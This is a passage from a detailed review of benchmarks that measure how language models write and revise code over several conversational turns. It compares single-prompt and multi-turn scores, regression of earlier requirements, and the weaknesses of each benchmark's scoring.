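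The feedback results follow a different pattern. Wang and colleagues average them over pairs of turns, so the smallest strict score above zero for 40 tasks would be one success in 80, or 1.25%. If some sessions had already ended, the minimum would be higher. Yet GPT-4o's conversation accuracy on repository tasks was 0.4% in turns 17 and 18. Conversation accuracy is also often higher than the current-turn score. On standalone functions in turns 3 and 4, for example, Claude's conversation accuracy was 73.5% and its current-turn score was 58.5%. This can't happen with a strict score if both figures cover the same sessions, because code that satisfies every instruction also satisfies the newest one.

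If the scripted results are strict scores and the feedback results are fractions, the rise from 44.5% to 63.8% compares two different measures. The published results still limit what Claude's cumulative fraction in scripted sessions could have been. Let s be the strict score in turn t and a the current-turn score. Sessions that satisfy everything count in full. Sessions that satisfy only the newest instruction count for at least 1/t each, and no session that misses an instruction can count for more than (t − 1)/t. The cumulative fraction f must therefore lie in this range:

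s + (a − s)/t ≤ f ≤ s + (1 − s)(t − 1)/t

In turn 3, Claude had a strict score of 55.7% and a current-turn score of 78.6%, so its cumulative fraction was between 63% and 85%. Over turns 1 to 7, the fraction averaged between 49% and 82%. The feedback result of 63.8% falls inside that range, so we can't tell whether feedback helped Claude.

The declines for the two Qwen models are more certain. A strict score cannot exceed the cumulative fraction for the same code, so switching from strict scores to fractions would make a decline look smaller than it was. But feedback sessions were longer, and the extra turns may have lowered the average.

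The change of scale is an inference from the published numbers, and confirming it would require the code that produced the scores. The tables also seem to contain at least one other error. Turn 1 has only one instruction, so the current-turn score and conversation accuracy should be identical, but Qwen-Coder-Turbo has 35% on one and 30% on the other for repository tasks.

### Refining a requirement step by step

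Scripted tests can give a model credit for something its earlier code already did. Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Eval*, tried to prevent this by running each turn's tests on the previous turn's reference solution. If the old solution passed, they revised the tests.

The benchmark has 443 Python and Java tasks adapted from older single-prompt benchmarks. Each task has two to five turns, for a total of 1,857. A language model splits each complete description into a core requirement and later ones that add features, cover unusual inputs or change the design. Other model calls evaluate the split and order the requirements by their dependencies. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers, Zhan and colleagues removed 24 Python repository tasks that at least one of three models had solved without seeing the surrounding project.

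Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a reference solution and tests for every turn. Once the new solution had passed the tests and the previous turn's solution had failed them, another model looked for tests that checked something not specified in the requirement, such as the exact wording of an error message.

These checks lowered the Python scores substantially. Qwen3-Coder's average turn score on Python functions fell from 65.6% to 52.3%, and the share of sessions it completed fell from 31.7% to 19.7%. On Java functions, its average turn score fell by only two percentage points. Zhan and colleagues treat lower scores as evidence of better tests, although unfairly strict tests would lower scores too. Three developers who reviewed 80 of the tasks found little wrong with the tests, rating them 4.7 out of 5 on average.

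Zhan and colleagues report two main scores. Average accuracy is the mean of the success rates in turns 1 to 5, and the completion rate is the share of sessions in which the model passes every turn. Because the tests in each turn focus on the new requirement, a completed session need not end with code that satisfies all the earlier ones. Four of the eleven models had these results on single functions when they worked from their own earlier code:

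| Model | Python: average accuracy | Python: completion | Java: average accuracy | Java: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.2% | 16.2% | 51.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.3% | 19.7% | 56.5% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 20.4% | 53.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.4% | 19.0% | 48.5% | 20.4% |

The model with the highest average accuracy did not complete the most sessions in either language. In Python, Qwen3-235B had higher average accuracy than DeepSeek-V3.1 but completed 23 of the 142 sessions, compared with DeepSeek's 29. The six-session difference may be due to chance, but it shows that a ranking by turns can differ from a ranking by sessions.

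Given its turn scores, Qwen3-Coder would complete about 10% of sessions if its failures on Python functions were independent and its success rate in each turn were the same for short and long tasks. The actual rate was twice that, so failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

#### Own code and reference code

Zhan and colleagues also ran each session with the reference solutions in place of the model's own earlier code. Qwen3-Coder's average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 66.9% on Python functions and from 56.5% to 68.3% on Java functions. Its completion rate increased by only about three percentage points in each language.

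The small change in completion results largely from the scoring. If a model fails turn 2 and then starts turn 3 from correct code, it may pass turn 3 and raise its average accuracy, but it can't complete the session because it has already failed a turn. Sessions without a failure gain little, because the model's own code was already good enough to pass. A low completion rate with reference code therefore doesn't show that earlier mistakes are unimportant.

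Some of the difference may also be random. The two versions should be the same in turn 1, because there is no earlier code. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning solved 46.5% of the Python functions in one version and 52.1% in the other, a larger gap than Qwen3-Coder's gain in completion.

Repository tasks were harder. GPT-5 mini had the best average accuracy in Python, at 39.5%, but completed only 6.7% of sessions. In Java, Qwen3-235B had an average accuracy of 23.4% and completed 20% of sessions. These two Java figures are close because average accuracy weights every turn number equally, even though few tasks reach the later turns. The published percentages imply that 40 Java tasks have a second turn, 33 have a third, 15 have a fourth and only four have a fifth. None of the eleven models passed the fifth turn in any of those four when using its own code. If every attempted turn counted equally,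 Qwen3-235B's average would be about 33%.

#### How much of the conversation to keep

A developer can continue an existing conversation or start a new one with only the current code. Zhan and colleagues compared these approaches, along with a third in which the model received all the instructions so far but none of its earlier code. Qwen3-Coder completed the following shares of sessions:

| Material in the prompt | Python functions | Java functions | Python repositories | Java repositories |
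|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 19.7% | 19.2% | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| Latest code and new instruction | 21.1% | 22.7% | 3.4% | 32.5% |
| All instructions, no earlier code | 13.4% | 20.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Sending only the latest code worked at least as well as sending the full conversation, and it used fewer tokens. The improvement on functions was smaller than might be expected if long conversations were the main cause of failure. However, these sessions have at most five turns, so they provide little evidence about much longer ones. The gain was larger on Java repositories, with 13 completed sessions instead of six. But on Python repositories, the small model gpt-oss-20B had lower average accuracy without the conversation and completed no sessions.

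### Functions that reuse earlier functions

In the sessions described so far, the model keeps revising the same piece of code. In *CodeFlowBench*, the model writes a new function in each turn and can call the functions it wrote before. In one task, it writes code to build a web address over three turns. The first function returns the usual port number for a type of address, such as 80 for "http". The second adds the port to the website's name only if it differs from the usual one, and the third uses its result to assemble the complete address.

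The main part of the benchmark has 5,258 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. About 130 more come from public software projects. For each problem, a program divides a correct solution into functions and orders them so that each comes after the functions it depends on. It then runs the solution and records each function's inputs and outputs to use as tests. A language model writes the descriptions. This method makes new problems easy to add, but the model being tested has to follow one way of dividing up the solution.

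A session ends at the first failed function, so a model completes a problem only if every function passes. On 1,000 of the competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash completed 48.4%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31.6% and GPT-5 26.5%. On the problems from software projects, all three models completed 33% to 35%.

All three did better when they wrote every function in a single response, solving 65.5%, 47.9% and 37.6% of the competition problems respectively. But the two methods may not be equally strict. The single-response prompt mentions testing only for the final function, through the program's input and output. If the other functions aren't tested separately in that setting, a mistake in one of them could end a multi-turn session but go unnoticed in a single response.

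The benchmark also reports how far each model got. Some averages of its Pass Turn score are below 1, so the score apparently counts the turns passed before the first failure. Dividing it by the number of functions gives the fail-stop credit, shown here in brackets:

| Functions in the problem | Problems in the sample | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 0.45 (45%) | 0.22 (22%) | 0.19 (19%) |
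| 2 | 437 | 1.39 (69%) | 1.10 (55%) | 0.95 (48%) |
| 3 | 188 | 1.62 (54%) | 1.29 (43%) | 1.22 (41%) |
| 4 | 58 | 1.80 (45%) | 1.70 (43%) | 1.78 (45%) |

GPT-5 solved 19% of the problems with one function but, judging by its overall score, completed about 30% of those with two or more. Some competition problems need only a short function but depend on a difficult mathematical idea. Longer problems often begin with a simple helper function, which earns some credit even if the model can't solve the rest.

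No model solved a problem with more than six functions. But the sample includes only seven such problems, and problems with many functions tend to have high difficulty ratings on Codeforces. The failures may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the problems as to the number of turns.

To find out how many later successes fail-stop scoring misses, the benchmark's creators let models continue on 100 problems, replacing each failed function with a correct one. The average number of functions solved per problem rose only from 1.19 to 1.35 for Gemini, from 0.80 to 0.87 for GPT-5 and from 0.79 to 0.87 for Claude. They conclude that a model that fails an early function usually can't write the later ones either. But most problems have three functions or fewer, so few turns remain after a failure.

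Correct earlier code seems to have helped more in Zhan and colleagues' sessions, perhaps because the models had to revise the same code in every turn. A mistake from an earlier turn can then directly make the next test fail. When a problem is made of separate functions, the model still has to solve the next part even if all the earlier parts are correct.

*CodeFlowBench* also examined a sample of errors by hand. On competition problems, 52% of Gemini's errors came from incomplete reasoning, such as overlooking an unusual input or choosing an algorithm that was too slow. On problems from software projects, the most common error, at 41%, was misunderstanding the overall goal or how the functions should work together. Another 22% involved missing imports, constants or shared data, which can make a function fail in the full program even if its own logic is correct.

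## The same task given at once or over several turns

Researchers can separate the effect of a long conversation from the difficulty of its later instructions by giving a model the same requirements in a single prompt and over several turns, then running the same tests on the final code. Both versions specify the same program, so the difficulty of the task can't explain a difference in the scores. *Found in Conversation* (2026) calls the versions information-equivalent if the single prompt contains exactly the information in all the user's messages combined.

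Some differences remain even then. Over several turns the model writes more responses, and each one after the first follows the model's own earlier code, which may contain mistakes. Researchers also usually have to reword a task to split it into turns.

### One instruction, one turn later

In an earlier version of *CodeIF-Bench*, Wang and colleagues either attached an instruction to the original task or sent it in a second turn, after the model had written its first version. Either way, the code had to pass both the original tests and the tests for the new instruction. They used 427 instructions for standalone functions and 335 for repository tasks. Five of the nine models had these results:

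| Model | Functions: one turn | Functions: two turns | Repository tasks: one turn | Repository tasks: two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 51.4% | 46.2% | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% | 48.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 50.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.1% | 47.4% | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo | 40.1% | 32.3% | 7.2% | 8.5% |

On standalone functions, seven of the nine models did worse with two turns, and the average fell from 43.7% to 41.1%. GPT-4o's gain was 12 of the 427 instructions, which could easily be chance. On repository tasks, about as many models improved as declined. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from dividing the request, though they had thought it might make the request easier.

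They also fine-tuned two small models on about 6,500 single-turn examples. Qwen-Coder-7B improved from 38.2% to 43.4% when given the whole task at once but fell from 36.9% to 35.4% over two turns. DeepSeek-Coder-7B gained 3.3 percentage points in both settings. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples therefore doesn't always help a model revise its own code.

### Adding style rules one at a time

*SWE-IF*, first released as Vibe Checker in October 2025, adds five rules about how to write code to each of 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The rules come from a set of 30, which includes limits on line length and on the number of branches in a function, as well as formats for documentation. Linters (programs that check source code for style faults) and similar checkers test whether the code follows each rule.

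In the single-prompt version, the model receives the task and all the rules together. In the multi-turn version, it writes a program first and then receives one rule per turn. Only the final code is scored. The instruction-level score is the share of rules that this code follows, and the task-level score is the share of tasks in which the code follows every rule.

Neither score measures whether the program works. To measure that, the benchmark runs the original tests and calculates functional regression, (S₀ − Sₖ) ÷ S₀, where S₀ is the model's success rate without rules and Sₖ is its rate with k rules. Claude 4 Opus solved 51.1% of the BigCodeBench tasks without rules, so its regression of 3.8% over several turns means it still solved 49.1%.

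Across 31 models, giving the rules one at a time raised the task-level score by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on BigCodeBench and by about 8 on LiveCodeBench. It also broke more programs. With five rules, average regression on BigCodeBench was 5.8% in a single prompt and 9.3% over several turns. The gap on LiveCodeBench was smaller. Individual models often departed from these averages:

| Tasks and model | Regression: single prompt | Regression: several turns | All five rules followed: single prompt | All five rules followed: several turns |
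|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Claude 4 Opus | −2.1% | 3.8% | 46.8% | 42.1% |
| BigCodeBench, GPT-5 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude 4 Opus | 9.0% | 2.3% | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 6.8% | 9.0% | 41.0% | 50.1% |

Negative regression means that the model solved more tasks with the rules than without them. On BigCodeBench, Claude 4 Opus followed fewer rules over several turns than in a single prompt. On LiveCodeBench, five of the seven leading models, including Claude 4 Opus, showed less regression over several turns than in a single prompt.

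*SWE-IF* suggests that models put correctness first when they must satisfy everything in one pass, while separate turns let them revise the code for each rule. But the multi-turn version also gives the model six responses instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra responses.

The benchmark scores rules and function separately, so it is unclear whether a single prompt or several turns produces more programs that both work and follow every rule. Over several turns, GPT-5 solved about 65% of the LiveCodeBench problems and followed all five rules in 50%, so between 15% and 50% of its programs did both. With a single prompt, the range is 8% to 41%.

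### Expansion, editing and refactoring

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs were correct and secure after three turns. Its benchmark, MT-Sec, starts from 792 single-prompt tasks in which a careless solution creates a security weakness. GPT-4o turned each task into three sessions, each of a different type, and security experts checked that the sessions still contained everything the original tests required.

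In one task, the model must write a function that runs system commands. In the expansion session, the user asks for a function that runs commands without arguments, then with one argument, then with any number. In the editing session, the user requests a fixed command and later decides that the function should accept any command. In the refactoring session, the user describes the whole function at the start and then asks the model to reorganise the code without changing what it does. In all three sessions, the final program must pass the original correctness and security tests.

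| Model | Single prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5% | 14.6% | 17.2% | 27.5% |

Rawal and colleagues report 20 to 27% fewer correct and secure programs in multi-turn sessions than with single prompts. Claude Opus 4 averaged 40.0% over the three types of multi-turn session, which is 12 percentage points, or 23%, below its single-prompt score. Aider, a harness for coding agents, slightly improved GPT-5's single-prompt score but lowered its multi-turn scores.

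To test whether longer prompts caused the lower scores, the researchers replaced the first two turns with requests from unrelated tasks. On the part of the benchmark they tested this way, o4-mini scored 56.8% with a single prompt, 58% after two unrelated turns and 38.7% in expansion sessions, so prompt length can't explain its decline. Length may matter more for weaker models, since Qwen3-8B lost about 6 points after unrelated turns and 12 in expansion sessions.

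Expansion sessions also ask for intermediate steps that the original prompt doesn't mention. Rawal and colleagues checked the effect of these steps by putting all three expansion requests into one prompt:

| Model | Original prompt | All three requests in one prompt | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

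Between 72% and 82% of each model's loss appeared only when the requests arrived in separate turns. Some of that may come from the scoring. The researchers join the code from all three turns of an expansion session before testing it, so code left over from an early turn could cause a failure.

In a small trial with 50 tasks, o4-mini's success rate fell further as sessions got longer, from 54% with a single prompt to 48% over three turns and 38% over ten. Most failures were repairable, however. When Aider could run the real tests and retry up to three times, o3's success rate rose from 67.2% to 98.9% with a single prompt and from 37.8% to 92.7% in expansion sessions.

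### Requirements revealed piece by piece

A developer may also begin with a request that leaves out essential details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) simulated this by dividing complete instructions from older benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One coding task is to write a function that detects whether a bank balance ever drops below zero. In the divided version, the user first states this aim, then explains in later messages that the input is a list of transactions, that the balance starts at 0, and what the function should return.

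GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. If the model under test asks a question, the simulated user can reply with the relevant piece. Each task also has two single-prompt versions, the original instruction and a bulleted list of all the pieces. Comparing these two shows how much of any loss comes from rewording the task.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 100 instructions for each of six kinds of task, with ten runs per instruction. A multi-turn session succeeds if any answer along the way is correct, whereas a single prompt allows only one answer. The scoring therefore favours the multi-turn version. Even so, scores were much lower over several turns on the coding tasks, which came from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench:

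| Model | Original prompt | Bulleted list | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

Across all six kinds of task, Laban and colleagues conclude that rewording explains little of the loss, because models scored 95% as high with the bulleted list as with the original. Rewording explains more on code, where about 30% of the average loss already appears with the bulleted list. The share is close to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for o3.

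#### Lower ability or lower consistency

Laban and colleagues used the repeated runs to split the loss into two parts. A model's aptitude on a task is the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly how well it does on a good run. Its unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They calculated both for each task, then averaged over tasks.

Their own example has ten tasks. With a single prompt, the model always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, so it averages 90%. Over several turns, its average falls to 60%. This could happen in different ways:

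| Results over several turns | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves six tasks, never solves four | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, never solves one | 60% | 90% | 90 points |

Across all models and tasks, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, but its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less consistent, rather than less able.

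For code, that conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Each run scores either 0 or 100, so a problem the model solves in three of ten runs has the same aptitude and unreliability as one it solves in seven. If a model goes from solving a problem every time to solving it in three of ten runs, the entire drop counts as increased unreliability. High aptitude, like a high pass@k, doesn't mean that a typical run will succeed.

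#### The effect of earlier answers

In another experiment, on code and three other kinds of task, the user ended the conversation by saying the earlier answers were wrong and listing every requirement again. This raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 76.6%. When GPT-4o received the same kind of list in a new conversation, it averaged 90.9%. The model had all the information by the last message in both cases, so the earlier conversation probably caused most of the remaining gap.

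Models also seem to hold on to early guesses. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in multi-turn sessions, compared with 668 from the original prompt. On code and maths, sessions scored 30.9% when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4% when it first did so in the last fifth. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

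*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. Adding a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions considerably reduced the loss. *Found in Conversation* used training instead, and closed 75 to 100% of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores on the maths task from Laban and colleagues.

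Newer models still do worse when a task is spread over several turns. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the best coding agents completed about 50% of tasks from a full description but only 25 to 27% when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues studied conversations in which the user also replaces or withdraws requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of their tasks from a single prompt, 34.4% after a few such changes and 18.4% after many. Only 20 of their 125 tasks involve writing general-purpose code, so these results are weak evidence about programming in particular.

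Zhang and colleagues also ran conversations of equal length in which the user gave the complete final task in the first turn and then only confirmed it. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single prompt and 0.469 for the changing conversations. Extra turns alone lowered the score only slightly. In this control, the requirements neither changed nor were revealed gradually, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed to the rest of the drop.

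### The position of an instruction

Unlike *CodeIF-Bench*, *SWE-IF* shuffles its rules for each task, so the effect of a rule's position can be separated from the effect of its difficulty. Models followed the first rule best when the rules were given in a single prompt and the last rule best when they were given over several turns.

One likely reason is that no later edit can break the last rule. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the first rule is exposed to the most edits, yet on BigCodeBench models followed the middle rules worst, even though the prompts were only a few hundred tokens long. Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern when models summarised documents that arrived over eight turns. In the final summaries, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

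The position of security advice in a session also affects scores. Rawal and colleagues added a description of the likely weakness, and ways to avoid it, at different points in expansion sessions. The score of o4-mini rose from 30.6% to 33.9% with the advice in the first turn and to 35.5% with it in the last. Repeating the advice in every turn helped less (32.3%), partly because some models rewrote security code that was already correct. But DeepSeek-V3 did better with the advice in the first turn than in the last.

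### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much the model knows when it first writes code. In *SWE-IF*, the first turn describes everything the program must do, and later turns add only style rules. In the sessions of Laban and colleagues, the model has to guess the missing details or ask for them. Rawal and colleagues use the same final tests for all their sessions, so their results support this explanation. Claude Opus 4 lost only 4 points in refactoring sessions, which begin with a complete description, but 21 points in expansion sessions, which don't. A developer who already knows what a program should do would probably get better results by describing it fully in the first message.

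The studies also score different things. In *SWE-IF*, code follows style rules better when the task is given over several turns, but the program works more often on average with a single prompt, as in the other studies. Wang and colleagues require the code to pass the original tests and the new instruction's tests together, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on the other. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) also gives instructions either in advance or as follow-ups, but the checker is given both the old and the new code for a follow-up and only the new code otherwise, so the same yes-or-no score may rest on different evidence.

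Finally, some instructions require much larger changes than others. A model can shorten a line or add documentation while keeping the rest of the program. In Laban and colleagues' sessions, a detail that arrives late may call for a different algorithm, and the earlier code then hinders the model. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses on tasks where each new detail changes the whole solution.

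But asking for smaller edits doesn't necessarily keep the code correct and secure. In some editing sessions, Rawal and colleagues had models write only their changes in later turns, instead of the complete program. The share of correct and secure programs fell from 48.1% to 37.7% for o4-mini and from 42.9% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, although o3 lost only about 2 percentage points.

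## Whether earlier requirements survive later edits

A lower score over several turns does not reveal which requirements the model lost, or when it lost them. To find out, researchers have to rerun the old tests each time the code changes. Ma and colleagues did this with 542 short Python tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of the two older benchmarks with more thorough tests. They took every task through the same eight requests. After each one they calculated the regression pass rate, the average share of the original tests that still pass. Four of the six models had these results, in percent:

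| Turn | Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| 2 | Check inputs and reject invalid ones | 79.9 | 81.3 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| 3 | Accept numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 4 | Store results for reuse | 75.1 | 78.4 | 59.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | Add a new function | 75.1 | 78.5 | 63.8 | 47.8 |
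| 6 | Turn the code into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 47.4 |
| 7 | Add logging or usage statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 59.7 | 47.7 |
| 8 | Make the algorithm faster | 72.4 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 31.6 |

From turn 6 onwards, the tests call a method of the new class instead of a standalone function, but they check for the same answers. Of the other two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 84.5% to 55.0% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 77.5% to 51.7%. Depending on the model, the code for 40 to 73% of tasks passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the start.

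Code that lost some behaviour could still pass other tests. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each solved more than 400 tasks perfectly in turn 1. By turn 8, slightly under half of these failed at least one test, but only 2 to 3% failed every test. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Of the tasks it had solved, 82% failed at least one test and 34% failed every test.

### Losses concentrated in a few requests

GPT-4o lost 17.8 percentage points over the session, 14.3 of them in turns 2 and 3. Between turns 3 and 7 its code grew from 28 lines to 79, but its pass rate fell by only 1.1 points. The content of the requests therefore seems to matter more than the length of the session. As with *CodeIF-Bench*, however, the requests come in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a request's type from the effect of its position.

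Ma and colleagues conclude that later turns rarely restore lost behaviour, which is true of GPT-4o and Llama, but two other models regained a good deal. Qwen3-32B lost 23.2 points by turn 3 and had regained 17 of them by turn 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B dropped to 24.7% in turn 3 and later recovered to 56.8%. Its turn 3 programs were unusually long, averaging 175 lines, so some may have been incomplete.

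### Checks that reject valid inputs

Four of the researchers labelled a sample of 384 failing responses by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New code conflicts with earlier code or requirements | 214 | 55.7% |
| Model lost an earlier constraint or detail | 81 | 21.1% |
| Original function was already wrong in turn 1 | 48 | 12.5% |
| Code became too large, or the model dropped part of it | 41 | 10.7% |

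Without the 48 failures from turn 1, which can't be regressions, conflicts make up 64% of the cases and lost context 24%.

The most common single fault, with 110 cases, was over-strict validation: the model adds a check that rejects inputs the original task allows. Suppose a developer asks for input checks in the character-removal function, and the model adds these lines:

```python
if not string or not dirty_chars:
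    raise ValueError("Both inputs must be non-empty strings")
```

Before the edit, a call with "probasscurve" and an empty second string returned the whole word, since there was nothing to remove. After the edit, the same call stops with an error. The new input checks might look sensible to a developer, and only a test that passes an empty string would expose the mistake.

The second most common fault, with 102 cases, was new logic that contradicted the old and produced wrong answers. Half of these cases came from requests to add functionality or improve speed.

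The labels were fairly consistent, and all four researchers agreed on 277 cases. But the sample consists of failing responses rather than the edits that first caused a failure. If a bad check enters the code in turn 2 and stays through turn 8, it produces seven failing responses, any of which could be sampled. The shares therefore depend on how long each kind of fault lasts as well as how often it occurs.

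### What the original tests leave out

The tests cover only the first request, so a model could ignore almost every later one without failing any test it had already passed. It would only need to wrap its first function in a class in turn 6. If GPT-4o had made only that change, it would have finished at 90.2% instead of 72.4%. The regression pass rate penalises a model for making a small mistake in a requested change, but not for skipping the change.

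Some of the fixed requests also fit certain tasks poorly. In turn 3, the user asks the function to accept numbers written as text and convert them. The character-removal function works on text, so given "2024" and "0" it should return "224". A model that converts both inputs to numbers would fail the original tests, even though the user asked for such conversions. Ma and colleagues accept some unnatural requests to keep the sessions identical.

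Ma and colleagues also write that most multi-turn code benchmarks score each turn only with tests for the current request. They wrongly include *CodeIF-Bench*, whose conversation accuracy and forgetting ratio both cover earlier instructions. They do, however, add many more tasks and a study of causes.

### Retrying when an old test fails

Ma and colleagues tried two ways to protect earlier behaviour. The first, a recap, puts a one-line summary of each earlier change at the top of every new request. The second, which they call a verification gate, reruns the original tests after each turn. If fewer pass than before, the model receives its last correct code, the number of failed tests and the current request, and gets one more attempt. The gate keeps the new attempt if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected one.

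| Method | DeepSeek-V3: turn 1 | turn 8 | loss | Llama-3.1-8B: turn 1 | turn 8 | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87.6 | 75.8 | 11.8 | 76.1 | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| Recap | 91.2 | 80.1 | 11.1 | 76.1 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| Gate | 91.1 | 87.9 | 3.2 | 76.1 | 47.3 | 28.8 |
| Both | 90.5 | 87.0 | 3.5 | 76.1 | 42.3 | 33.8 |

The recap reduced DeepSeek's loss from turn 1 to turn 8 by less than a point. DeepSeek's final score was 4.3 points higher with the recap, but its score was already 3.6 points higher in turn 1, before the recap had begun. Ma and colleagues attribute the different starting scores to randomness in the company's service.

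The gate's effect is much larger, but the same tests trigger the retry and produce the score. Because the gate keeps the better attempt, a retry can't lower the score for that turn, and even two random attempts would raise it on average. Nothing checks whether the retry carried out the new request, so a model could return its last correct code unchanged and count as a success. A fairer evaluation would use half of the tests for the gate and the other half for scoring, and add tests for the new request.

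A developer with good tests could still use such a gate to catch regressions. The published gain is best read as an upper estimate of how much the gate would help with behaviour those tests don't cover.

### Newer agents in real projects

Current coding agents work in much larger programs. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on 61 tasks from 34 software projects, running every model in the Claude Code harness. Each task has two to eight stages, about 3.4 on average, and each stage adds requirements without withdrawing any. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later for the connecting lines to follow when a shape moves. After each stage, the testers check whether the program meets all the requirements so far and keeps the project's original behaviour.

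Feng and colleagues ran every task three ways. Agents completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. The figure rose to 64.1% when the user also reported failures and allowed up to two corrections per stage.

In most of the earlier comparisons, models did better with a single prompt. Here the staged version gave agents several working sessions instead of one, and they used an average of 12.1 million tokens per run, compared with 6.9 million with one session. The extra work may account for much of the gain. Each stage also begins with a program the agent can run and inspect.

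When a later request contained information the user had not given before, the agents implemented it on the first response in 717 of 927 cases. In 76 of the 717, another stated requirement was unmet. Some had never worked, and later edits had broken others.

#### Retention and recovery

To measure how well working behaviour lasts, Feng and colleagues counted requirements that had passed at least once and that the testers checked again at a later stage. There were 642, of which 569 (88.6%) passed every later check. A requirement that broke and was working again by the end counts as lost. The same requirement can appear in the 642 up to twelve times, once for each model. The count excludes requirements the agent never satisfied and those that arrived in the last stage, which no later edit could break.

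Recovery is a separate measure that begins with a failure. In 733 cases, the code failed at least one check after the agent's first response to a stage, and the user reported the problem. The agents made everything work within two corrections in 113 of them (15.4%). Retention follows single requirements that worked, while recovery follows whole stages that didn't, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other:

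| Model | Tasks completed | Retention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 57 of 57 | 7 of 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.5% | 61 of 62 | 7 of 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.5% | 52 of 62 | 14 of 57 |
| Grok 4.6 | 63.9% | 33 of 46 | 18 of 73 |

Grok recovered from the largest share of failures but kept the smallest share of its working requirements. In a task on NextChat, a chat program, it repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from running properly. It added profile, launch, status and theme features over the remaining four stages without fixing the error, and finished with one of six requirements working.

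GPT-6 Astra had perfect retention across the 57 cases, but Feng and colleagues recorded two regressions in its runs outside those cases. Its low recovery is less worrying than it looks, because the failures it leaves may be the hardest to repair.

The recovery rate depends heavily on a few tasks. The nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the 733 failures, and agents recovered from only 14 of those. The recovery rate for the other tasks was 26%. A bug that the agent can't fix makes every later stage fail too, so one bug can add several failures to the count.

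The 88.6% also can't be compared with Ma and colleagues' finding that 40 to 73% of tasks lost behaviour. A task with many tests has many chances to fail one it passed earlier, while retention is measured separately for each requirement. The newer sessions were shorter, too, and the agents could run their code before replying. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these two studies.

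### One rule and one unrelated edit

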